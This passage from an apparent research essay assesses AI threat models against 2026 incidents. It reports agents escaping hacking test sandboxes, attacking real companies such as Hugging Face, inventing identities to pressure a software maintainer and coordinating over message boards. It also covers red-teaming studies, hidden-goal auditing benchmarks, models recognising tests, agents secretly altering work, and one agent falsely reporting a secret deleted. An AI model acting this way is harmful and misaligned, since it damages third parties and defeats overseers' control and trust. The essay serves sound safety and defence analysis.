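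The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published software with hidden malicious code, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

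Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to behave as intended. That seems fair where a model mistook a real company for part of the exercise, because Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four runs after recognising that the company was real.

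AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing it.

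Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. Some of the runs influenced others, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 independently misbehaves about a fifth of the time.

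Anthropic's far lower rate, six runs in 141,006, isn't directly comparable with AISI's. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins during tests it believed it had sealed off, while AISI also counted attempts, in a test with an open connection.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It expected agents to use the connection to download tools and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people.

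Some agents got stuck in all three organisations' tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had been unable to reach its fictional target. Some of AISI's instructions misled the agent into concluding that it could not solve the task within the rules, though it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. Testers working from a list of dangerous capabilities would have no particular reason to check for tasks that nobody can solve, because such a task is not a capability.

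### People who misuse models on purpose

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation, detected by the company in September, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to carry out much of the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, reports that this method has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

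In the September report, one group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The group spied on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and reached some of its targets through companies that run guest wifi in hotels. Criminals stole data from a technology provider and got into an airline's systems. They also claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

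The crimes and the kinds of culprit are familiar, although some defenders might not have listed hotel wifi and car chargers. But AI has made it harder to rank the culprits by risk. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that a user's risk now depends on how well they organise AI agents, and no longer on their technical skill. A threat model based on the assumption that only a skilled team can run a large attack is therefore out of date.

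The September report also describes five cases of possible biological misuse. The safeguards on Anthropic's 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but the people in these cases were working scientists, some with state or military connections. Several reached Claude through resellers that evaded its regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, one service passed it to a competitor's model. These cases suggest that the safeguards were aimed at the wrong sort of user. They are weaker evidence that anyone was preparing an attack, because Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

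Most of this misuse fell in fields that were already on at least one list of AI risks, but the lists differ. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). OpenAI's tracked categories include only two of these, cyber and biological misuse, which take up 47 of the 139 pages that Anthropic devotes to the six areas other than distillation. Influence operations, which European law covers as harmful manipulation, take up another 40 pages, and surveillance and conventional weapons together take up 48.

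Page counts reflect which cases Anthropic chose to write about, and it chose them because they were notable rather than typical. Investigators who look for misuse in seven areas will also tend to find it in those areas. The report is good evidence that the dangers it lists are real, but it gives little reason to think that other dangers are rare.

### Answers to the three questions

The table combines some of the human misuse cases. Its answers involve judgement, especially about targets, because companies publish only part of their threat models.

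| Incident | Was the field of harm listed and tested? | Was the target in the threat model? | Was the attacker the one expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, cyber | Partly: OpenAI guarded against escape from the sandbox, but seems not to have expected a raid on another company | Partly: the framework covered an autonomous model, but not a large group of agents |
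| Claude models break into three organisations | Yes, cyber | No: Anthropic thought the models could not reach real systems | Mostly no: the usual filters and monitoring against misuse were off, and nobody was watching the model in real time |
| Agents act against real people in AISI's tests | Yes, cyber | No: AISI did not expect agents to target real people | Partly: AISI had weighed the risk for earlier models and accepted it |
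| State-backed groups and criminals use Claude to hack, 2025–26 | Yes, cyber | Mostly: governments and companies yes, car chargers perhaps not | Yes, though less skilled people can now run large attacks |
| Scientists use Claude for risky biology | Yes, biology | Unclear: nobody has shown that they planned an attack | Partly: earlier safeguards were aimed mainly at novices |

Every incident involved a field of harm that the threat models had listed. When people deliberately used AI to hack, the attackers and targets were mostly the expected ones. When models acted on their own, the threat models had predicted the target much less well and the attacker somewhat less well. In each of those cases, defences failed in or around a test environment that existed only to measure a known danger.

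The column of yeses is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Anthropic searched only the records of its hacking tests, so it could not have found incidents that happened elsewhere. OpenAI investigated more widely and found that some incidents had started outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it could not reach, and it tried to break through the software service to get them. The skill it used was on OpenAI's list, but locking down only the hacking tests would not have stopped it.

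### Who had warned of this

People had warned for years that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, a problem called reward hacking. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had described an agent in a boat-racing game that repeatedly collected the same rewards instead of finishing the race. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) notes that he had already been calling such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways nobody wanted.

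A more recent warning came in May 2026, when METR published a review of 44 incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. According to an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the incidents involved deception. Anyone who read this had good reason to expect cheating on a long and difficult hacking test, though not necessarily a break-in at another company.

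OpenAI had warnings of its own. The agent with the spreadsheet failed to get out on 8 May, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had seen an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alarm led security staff to trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The software service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' access, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

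Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. This is close to Aven's category of surprises that other people know about but the analysts do not. The people who knew worked for the same company, so better internal reporting might have helped more than any search for new threats.

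AISI's error was closer to Aven's category of events that analysts list and then dismiss, although AISI had accepted a risk rather than ruled it out. Anthropic's error was even simpler, because its staff relied on an assumption about the internet connection that they or Irregular could have tested before the exercise began.

None of these warnings was a forecast that agents from separate tests would organise themselves and attack another company. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls it a major warning shot. As the title shows, even someone who studies AI risk professionally had not expected it.

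### Two readings of the same record

People who favour prioritising known dangers can cite these incidents. All the break-ins depended on hacking skill, which the lists had named years before. The companies also had safeguards against it, but had switched them off for the tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but their claims are plausible because many of those safeguards are designed to block hacking.

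On this reading, the remedy is to take the listed danger more seriously. Researchers who study a dangerous virus don't need a new theory of risk to know it might escape. OpenAI's security lessons are mostly old, such as giving each system only the access it needs and never relying on a single barrier.

Critics of the lists can answer that testers did not treat their own tests as dangerous, even though the lists named hacking as a danger. The testers removed safeguards from capable models because they saw the tests as measurements, and the filters they removed were designed mainly to block human users' requests for harmful help. Anthropic accepts that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk, and that people now need to think about such threats differently. AISI warns that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside research settings, as well as from people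 who misuse public models.

The comparison with a virus laboratory supports the critics. Laboratories have containment rules because people realized that studying a pathogen creates a danger separate from the one being studied. AI testers had sandboxes, but they had not updated their precautions to match what the models could do.

The incidents seem to support the critics on one practical point. Another test of hacking skill would probably not have prevented any of them, because the testers already knew the models were skilled and were measuring exactly how skilled. No one asked where an agent with those skills could go, starting with the machines nearest to it.

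A search that starts from a known capability and examines the systems around it can be quick. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found suspicious records that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had the great advantage of knowing what to look for, because OpenAI had just described a similar case. Even so, such searches seem worth the effort.

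The incidents offer much less support for the broader search that some critics want. A security engineer with permission to attack the test environment might well have found the fault in OpenAI's software service, but an expert on food distribution or court records would have been unlikely to find it.

### A small sample, mostly self-reported

When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The case for a pattern became stronger on 4 August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI and a second independent tester had both found more cases. But the second tester's cases also involved models from OpenAI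 and Anthropic. The best-documented incidents all happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards off, so they are a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

The developers also controlled much of the evidence. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so public information about the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also redact unpublished information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point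 out.

METR has since called for independent researchers to trace the causes of the misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without that investigation, it is hard to tell whether testers should have foreseen the behaviour from how they trained the models.

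None of the incidents was a catastrophe. The agents took credentials, code and some private data, and none of the organisations reported a death or losses near the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's document for regulators. The worst AI-related disaster could come from a listed danger or an unlisted one, and a handful of break-ins with limited damage do not show which is more likely.

Hindsight also makes the incidents look more predictable than they were. Once people know that agents escaped through a software service, that service looks like an obvious weak point, although OpenAI must have had many others that caused no trouble. Documents written before July are a fairer guide than later judgements. A careful reader of OpenAI's 2025 framework could have predicted that a model might one day escape its sandbox, but would have found it much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would then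 break into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was marking their test.

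## How researchers look for threats nobody has listed

In early 2026, about five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of AI agents misbehave, without a list of harms to check. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this style of testing for finding "unknown unknowns" because one real example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Manheim, a co-author, had earlier argued that AI's attack surface is nearly unlimited.

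### Open-ended red teaming

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model access to email, chat, persistent memory and control of a computer. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, which kept it away from anyone's personal files. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own operating instructions.

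The agents began by sending greetings to members of the laboratory. The researchers could then try anything they thought of, such as impersonating an owner, inventing an emergency or overloading a machine. Shapira and colleagues described eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly resisted.

In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with that person's approval it wiped its own email set-up. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Another agent refused to give a stranger its owner's Social Security number, then disclosed it when asked less directly. Other agents obeyed strangers or started processes that never stopped.

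Most of these harms were familiar. Security staff have dealt with leaked data, impersonation and overloaded machines for decades. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten common weaknesses in applications built on language models, and Shapira and colleagues match the agents' failures to five of them. The agents resisted some well-known tricks, including more than 14 versions of one attack that used false claims of authority.

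A few of the failures were less familiar because they depended on agents interacting. One agent read its own earlier messages in a shared chat channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Another, without being asked, gave a fellow agent a document that an attacker could edit to influence whoever followed it. Shapira and colleagues warned that agents can spread unsafe practices along with useful knowledge, and that most safety tests examine one agent at a time.

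OpenAI's agents swapped tens of thousands of messages and files in July. The paper gave anyone at OpenAI who had read it a reason to check whether agents in separate tests could reach each other. It gave much less reason to expect a raid on another company, because people had prompted most of what the agents in the paper did, and those agents rarely took the initiative even when their owners told them to.

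Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that such failures exist, so their study doesn't measure how common they are. Statistical methods can estimate how much a search has missed, but they need a fuller record than a selection of cases. The participants were all AI researchers, and they found the kinds of failure that AI researchers know how to look for, mostly harm to the agent's owner and the owner's computer. People in other jobs, such as court clerks, would probably have tried different things in the same two weeks.

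Still, a study with twenty volunteers and six agents costs little compared with a laboratory trial of 153 people, so AI companies have less excuse for the near-zero scores SaferAI gave their commitments to identifying unknown risks.

### Sorting what users do

A company's customers will try many things that its testers never thought of, and the company usually has a record of them. But it would be impractical and intrusive for people to read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Anthropic built to find patterns in these conversations without deciding beforehand what to look for.

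Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A model summarises each one, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The software turns the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups them with a standard algorithm. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio sorts thousands of groups into a hierarchy. An analyst can start from a broad heading, such as writing, and move down to a narrow one, such as spam written for search engines.

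One Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To check the results, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for ordinary topics, but it is little evidence of whether Clio would recognise an unusual one.

Anthropic has used Clio to look for harms it had not anticipated. It did so after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Clio also found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. The accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so someone reading them one at a time would probably have missed the coordination.

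Spam was already a known danger, though. Anthropic's other examples were accounts that generated sexual content in bulk or resold access to Claude, and its rules already forbade both. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which also broke existing rules. These examples show that Clio can find unknown cases of known abuse, but they are weak evidence that it can find a new kind of harm.

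Clio is also poorly suited to rare events. It normally discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how attackers might extract private information from systems like Clio, gives the example of discarding groups of fewer than 50 chats. Anthropic drops this protection in safety investigations, but Clio still works by finding what many conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues accept that it would not help with a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

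The method works much better for slow, widespread harms. An analyst who grouped early forum posts about ChatGPT by topic might well have seen posts about emotional dependence increasing, without needing a theory of dependence.

Researchers have tried a similar approach on training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measures how a model's responses to real users' prompts changed during a stage of training, compares those changes with the training examples, and groups the results. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and a set of contaminated examples. Nobody had specified any of these in advance, but a person still had to decide which groups mattered.

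### AI systems as auditors

Automated auditing uses one AI model to search for bad behaviour in another. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic made freely available in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the setting and simulates any tools the target model tries to use. A third model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that running 111 seeds on 14 models drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

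However, the seeds are also a list that people write. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on a related tool, describes Petri as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, which widens the search, but people still choose where it starts.

To test such auditors, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether the auditor can find it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, researchers at Anthropic set one agent to discover a goal that a model had been trained to conceal, and another to look for bad behaviour of any kind. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess it. The auditor had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any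 was right.

| Test | Auditor's method | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one hidden goal | One agent working alone | 13% of attempts |
| The same goal | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | Hundreds of probing conversations | 7 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
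| The same models | Chat plus a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% of attempts |
| The same models | Chat plus the best tool tested | 58.0% of attempts |

The best tool used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. It worked in more than 80% of attempts when the target had learned its fault from documents describing it. Its advantage over the other tools largely disappeared when the target had learned the fault from examples of the behaviour and had also gone through the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. A fault that arises by accident in a real model may resemble one learned in either of these ways, or neither.

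Petri's result shows how much the starting list matters. Auditors who had its transcripts did slightly worse overall than auditors who only chatted, but they spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17. For a fault concerning animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37 with the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the standard seeds cover a fairly narrow range of situations, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage, and were not designed to cover everything.

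These experiments are a fair test of searching in one respect, because the auditor did not know what it was looking for. But the researchers had thought of every fault before they planted it, so the experiments cannot show how often an auditor would notice a fault nobody had thought of. The auditor in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might well do better.

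At least one discovery was real rather than planted. While testing Claude 4 models, the Anthropic agent that searched for any kind of bad behaviour found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards gratitude and mystical themes. This does not seem like a catastrophic risk, but few people would have thought to test for it. The agent also produced a great many transcripts of possible problems, which a person had to review.

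In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought up workplaces where an agent's failure would do harm, simulated them with the automated testing tool Petri, and read the transcripts. Some agents secretly altered work they objected to or helped a user conceal fraud. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models, because they adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed, and another model might fail in a version they never tried.

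Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and researchers cannot simply correct for this because the effect differs between models. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Claude models misbehave more when researchers make a test harder to recognise, while in some other models lower awareness goes with less worrying behaviour. An auditor that has to invent a whole company tends to leave clues that the scenario is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore has the auditor continue from the record of a real coding session.

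Models could not reliably distinguish real tasks run through UK AISI's own testing software from the original records, but they still recognised some of the scenarios designed to test safety. AISI found no cases of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, which is mildly reassuring. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found in tests of coding agents that the information given to an auditor can also matter.

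Better auditors would still search only the model. They might find that it lies under pressure or breaks rules when a task is impossible, but they would not discover that a country's grain trade depends on one badly protected database unless somebody had thought to include the grain trade in the simulation.

### Pre-mortems, scenarios and horizon scanning

People who study the grain trade could find that database, and structured foresight is a way to ask such experts about possible threats. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and explain what caused it. In scenario work, they write out a chain of events in enough detail for others to find the weak links. In horizon scanning, they read widely across research and industry for early signs of possible dangers. All three methods produce descriptions of possible threats, which someone then has to investigate.

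Some evidence suggests that people think of more explanations for a disaster when they imagine it as certain. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely occurred than when they were told it might. But the experiment measured how many reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were correct.

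Forecasting tournaments check whether people were right, but only on questions somebody has already written. They can show who is better at estimating the chance of a pandemic, but they provide little evidence about who is better at noticing a danger missing from the questions. So the evidence that foresight methods find unlisted threats is mostly individual successes. Those are easy to overrate because people remember the warnings that turned out to be important and forget the rest.

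The results also depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem identified biology, chemistry and cyber, the fields that AI companies already test. A similar exercise with electricity traders, port managers and court clerks might well produce a different list. It would probably also produce some mistaken ideas about AI, so it would need someone who knew what the models could do.

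### Mirror life

The best recent example of a successful search comes from biology. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed components, and its DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

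Nobody has made one, but scientists had begun early work towards it. Two participants in the later warning recall in Think Global Health that some of its signatories had spent years pursuing the technology.

The danger arises because molecules recognise each other by shape. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," says the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. An immune system detects bacteria partly by fitting its own molecules to theirs. With mirror-image bacteria, many of those fits would fail, and an infection might spread through the body with little resistance. Other animals and plants could be vulnerable too.

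In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Such organisms could spread quickly across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's summary of the report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The scientists were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could be so dangerous, but became deeply concerned as they looked into it, according to a press summary, *Policy Forum* (2024).

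Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought this limit would do little harm to useful research. The danger remains very uncertain. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information to say definitively what the risk would be. He added that creating a mirror cell would be incredibly difficult to undo.

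The article in Science isn't binding, so its warning will have an effect only if other scientists and governments act on it. Several members of the group planned meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where others could challenge the findings and discuss what to do. The danger also appears in writing on AI, including *AI and Cheap Weapons*, so a search that began outside AI research has given evaluators a new threat to consider.

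The case complicates Manheim's contrast between biology and AI. The human body's evolved defences rely on invaders' molecules having the usual handedness, and a new kind of organism could lack it. Even one of the best-understood targets can evidently have an unanticipated attack surface, and specialists in that target traced this one.

It is hard to say how much credit funded risk research deserves. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) lists biosecurity experts in the group, along with specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. One of the biosecurity experts was Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding related to the work, though this doesn't show whether other institutions did.

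Chance played some part in finding the danger of mirror cells, because people who wanted to build them happened to be willing to doubt their own project. But they also had a definite technology to examine, and experts in the things it might harm worked through what would happen. A funder could arrange this deliberately by paying people who are developing a new capability to spend a few weeks with people who understand its possible targets, before anyone has a particular harm in mind. For AI, the engineers who build agents might meet with the staff who run a court's filing system.

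### What a search may tell attackers

Attackers can get new ideas from a search for unknown dangers, while a test of a known danger mostly shows them how well a model does something they already had in mind. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He notes that such risks are easy to overlook because they are subtler than direct physical threats.

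*Types of information hazards* describes several categories of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous idea that people could already have found. Attention hazards are a problem for researchers who look for threats by collecting what scattered experts know, because putting that knowledge in one place may help an attacker more than anything else they do.

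Mirror life involves an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Adamala and colleagues published their warning anyway, and asked other scientists to scrutinise their findings and do further research. They also wanted scientists and policymakers to discuss widely how to manage the danger. The case for publishing was stronger because they expected the technology to be at least a decade away. An attacker who read the warning could do little with it, while the well-meaning scientists most likely to build a mirror cell could still change course. Keeping quiet would have left those scientists working towards one without knowing the danger.

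That reasoning applies poorly to an attack that someone could carry out now. Suppose a search finds that AI agents could corrupt court records with one stolen password. A public report might reach criminals well before the courts had fixed the weakness. In software security, researchers commonly tell the maker privately and publish once a repair is ready. Even this can fail, as it did when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks before users had received the fixes. Courts have no single maker to tell, so the warning might have to go to hundreds of offices, any of which could leak it.

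Shapira and colleagues put the complete chat logs of their study online. This was probably reasonable, because their attacks used ordinary language and needed no special skill. Many people were also already using OpenClaw and needed to know what could go wrong. Publishing a working method for stopping food deliveries to a city would call for much more caution.

Secrecy also makes it harder for funders to judge whether a search is worth paying for. A search team can earn trust by publishing what it finds, but the findings that would best justify its budget may be the ones it should keep secret. Outsiders would then see only the minor discoveries and might conclude that the search was a waste of money. A few reviewers with security clearance, like those in the partnerships Hersman and Nelson propose, could confirm that a serious finding exists without describing it. The team should choose those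 reviewers, and decide who else will hear of a finding, before it starts looking, because consulting people about whether to keep a finding secret reveals it to them.

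## Protection that does not depend on naming the threat

Researchers who search for unlisted threats will miss some, and may have to keep their best findings secret. But people can prepare for a threat nobody has found if they can guess one step it will require. A thief who wants payroll records and a thief who wants medical records may both have to log in to the same server. Requiring a code from the owner's phone as well as a password will keep out many thieves of either kind, even if the person who set it up doesn't know what they want.

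Many attacks need access to something, leave traces, spread from one person or machine to another, and do lasting damage only if repairs are slow. A defence that targets any of these features can work against threats nobody has identified, but it will miss attacks that lack that feature. For example, an employee who is already logged in can copy records without any code.

### Attacks outside the historical record

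No biological attack by an individual or small group has killed more people than the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, argues that this record is a poor guide to the future. ("Out-of-distribution" is a statistical term for cases unlike the data someone has learned from.) Natural epidemics have killed far more people, including at least 75 million in the Black Death. Kaufman expects that starting a pandemic will take less and less knowledge, talent and money, until a small group could kill everyone.

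Kaufman also expects different attackers. A contagious virus is of little use to most terrorists, but he worries about the rare person who believes the planet would be better off without humans. Such a person has no reason to attempt a small attack, which would cause suffering without achieving the goal. These people would therefore not appear in the historical record until an attack on everyone became feasible.

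This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the figure of five deaths. We can infer little from it about how many such people exist, or how many of them could work competently in secret for years. Vasco Grilo replied to Kaufman that the danger also depends on how quickly people adopt protections and whether new technology helps attackers or defenders more.

Kaufman proposes six remedies, some of which require more knowledge of the threat than others. He wants companies that make biological materials to order to check who their customers are and to screen orders for pathogens, though only the screening requires some idea of what a dangerous order looks like. He wants developers to stop AI models from helping with biological attacks, and to build open models whose safeguards people can't easily remove. The other three remedies could help against a disease that nobody has yet described: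 early detection of pathogens that spread unnoticed, better and cheaper protective equipment, and faster testing of vaccines and medicines.

### Looking for anything that grows

Public health laboratories usually look for viruses in wastewater with tests that each detect one known pathogen. Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that metagenomic sequencing instead breaks all the genetic material in a sample into short fragments and reads them. Analysts can match the fragments to known organisms and study any that don't match.

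Defenders can also watch for growth. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, proposed comparing samples from around the world with historical levels to find anything increasing exponentially. A virus that causes a pandemic has to increase exponentially at first, whatever else is new about it.

The NAO, the research group that grew out of this idea, is especially concerned about a virus like HIV that spreads faster. People could carry it for years without serious symptoms, so doctors would not know to test for it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the group $3 million to expand its sequencing for one year. At the time, sequencing cost under $1,000 per billion read pairs (fragments read from both ends), an eighth of what the group had estimated two years earlier.

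The group, now called SecureBio Detection, takes part in CASPER, a network that sequences wastewater across the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 CASPER samples, collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. The Nucleic Acid Observatory gives a typical depth of about a billion read pairs per sample. At the price above, sequencing all 1,206 samples to that depth would cost roughly $1.2 million, excluding staff, transport and analysis.

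The network needs this much data because human viruses account for only about 1 in 10,000 of the sequences it reads. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, estimates that finding the virus that causes COVID-19 in a sample of city wastewater would take about $1,000 of sequencing if 1 in 1,000 people had it, which is 2,000 people in a city of two million.

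An earlier warning costs more. If the virus's share of the sample falls in proportion to the number of people infected, finding it at 1 in 10,000 would cost about $10,000 per sample. A tenfold difference in infections is a little over three doublings, so the extra $9,000 per sample would buy about three weeks of warning for a virus that doubled every week, and about ten months for one that doubled every three months. The method therefore has most to offer against slow epidemics that doctors are likely to miss.

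Testing wastewater from aircraft may cost less. McLaren and his collaborators collected it at Boston's airport and found that human viruses typically made up a share 13 times as large as in the city's wastewater, which would cut the $1,000 to about $75. They compared only four days of samples from one airport and one treatment plant. An aircraft sample also comes from fewer people, so it may miss rare infections.

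A targeted test is still cheaper for any one known virus. Similarly, a good vaccine protects against its own disease far better than a mask, but nobody can design the vaccine before identifying the disease. A respirator filters out airborne particles whichever pathogen they carry. Kaufman wants enough respirators to keep a society's core functions going during a pandemic while others develop a vaccine.

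Respirators depend on detection, since few people will wear one every day in case a pandemic has begun. They would also do almost nothing against the HIV-like virus that the NAO worries about, unless it spread through the air. A country that wanted to prepare for both that virus and an airborne one would have to pay for several general defences.

People can test some of these defences against surprises. The NAO hoped to begin tests in the second half of 2025 in which others would secretly add natural and engineered DNA to wastewater, to see how well its system detected them. It planned to start with simulated data and later use real engineered particles. The analysts would not know what to look for, but the tests could only include threats that the people preparing the samples had thought of.

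### Limits that apply whatever a model is doing

Computer security also has general defences, such as limiting an agent's permissions. An agent that can read a calendar but not change it will not delete next week's appointments, whether a criminal has tricked it, its training has gone wrong or its owner has typed a careless instruction. Limiting permissions doesn't require anyone to predict which of these will happen.

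OpenAI adopted several measures like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It now isolates programs that run code written by a model, and has designed its network so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. It has also cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of Astra, which makes them less useful to a thief.

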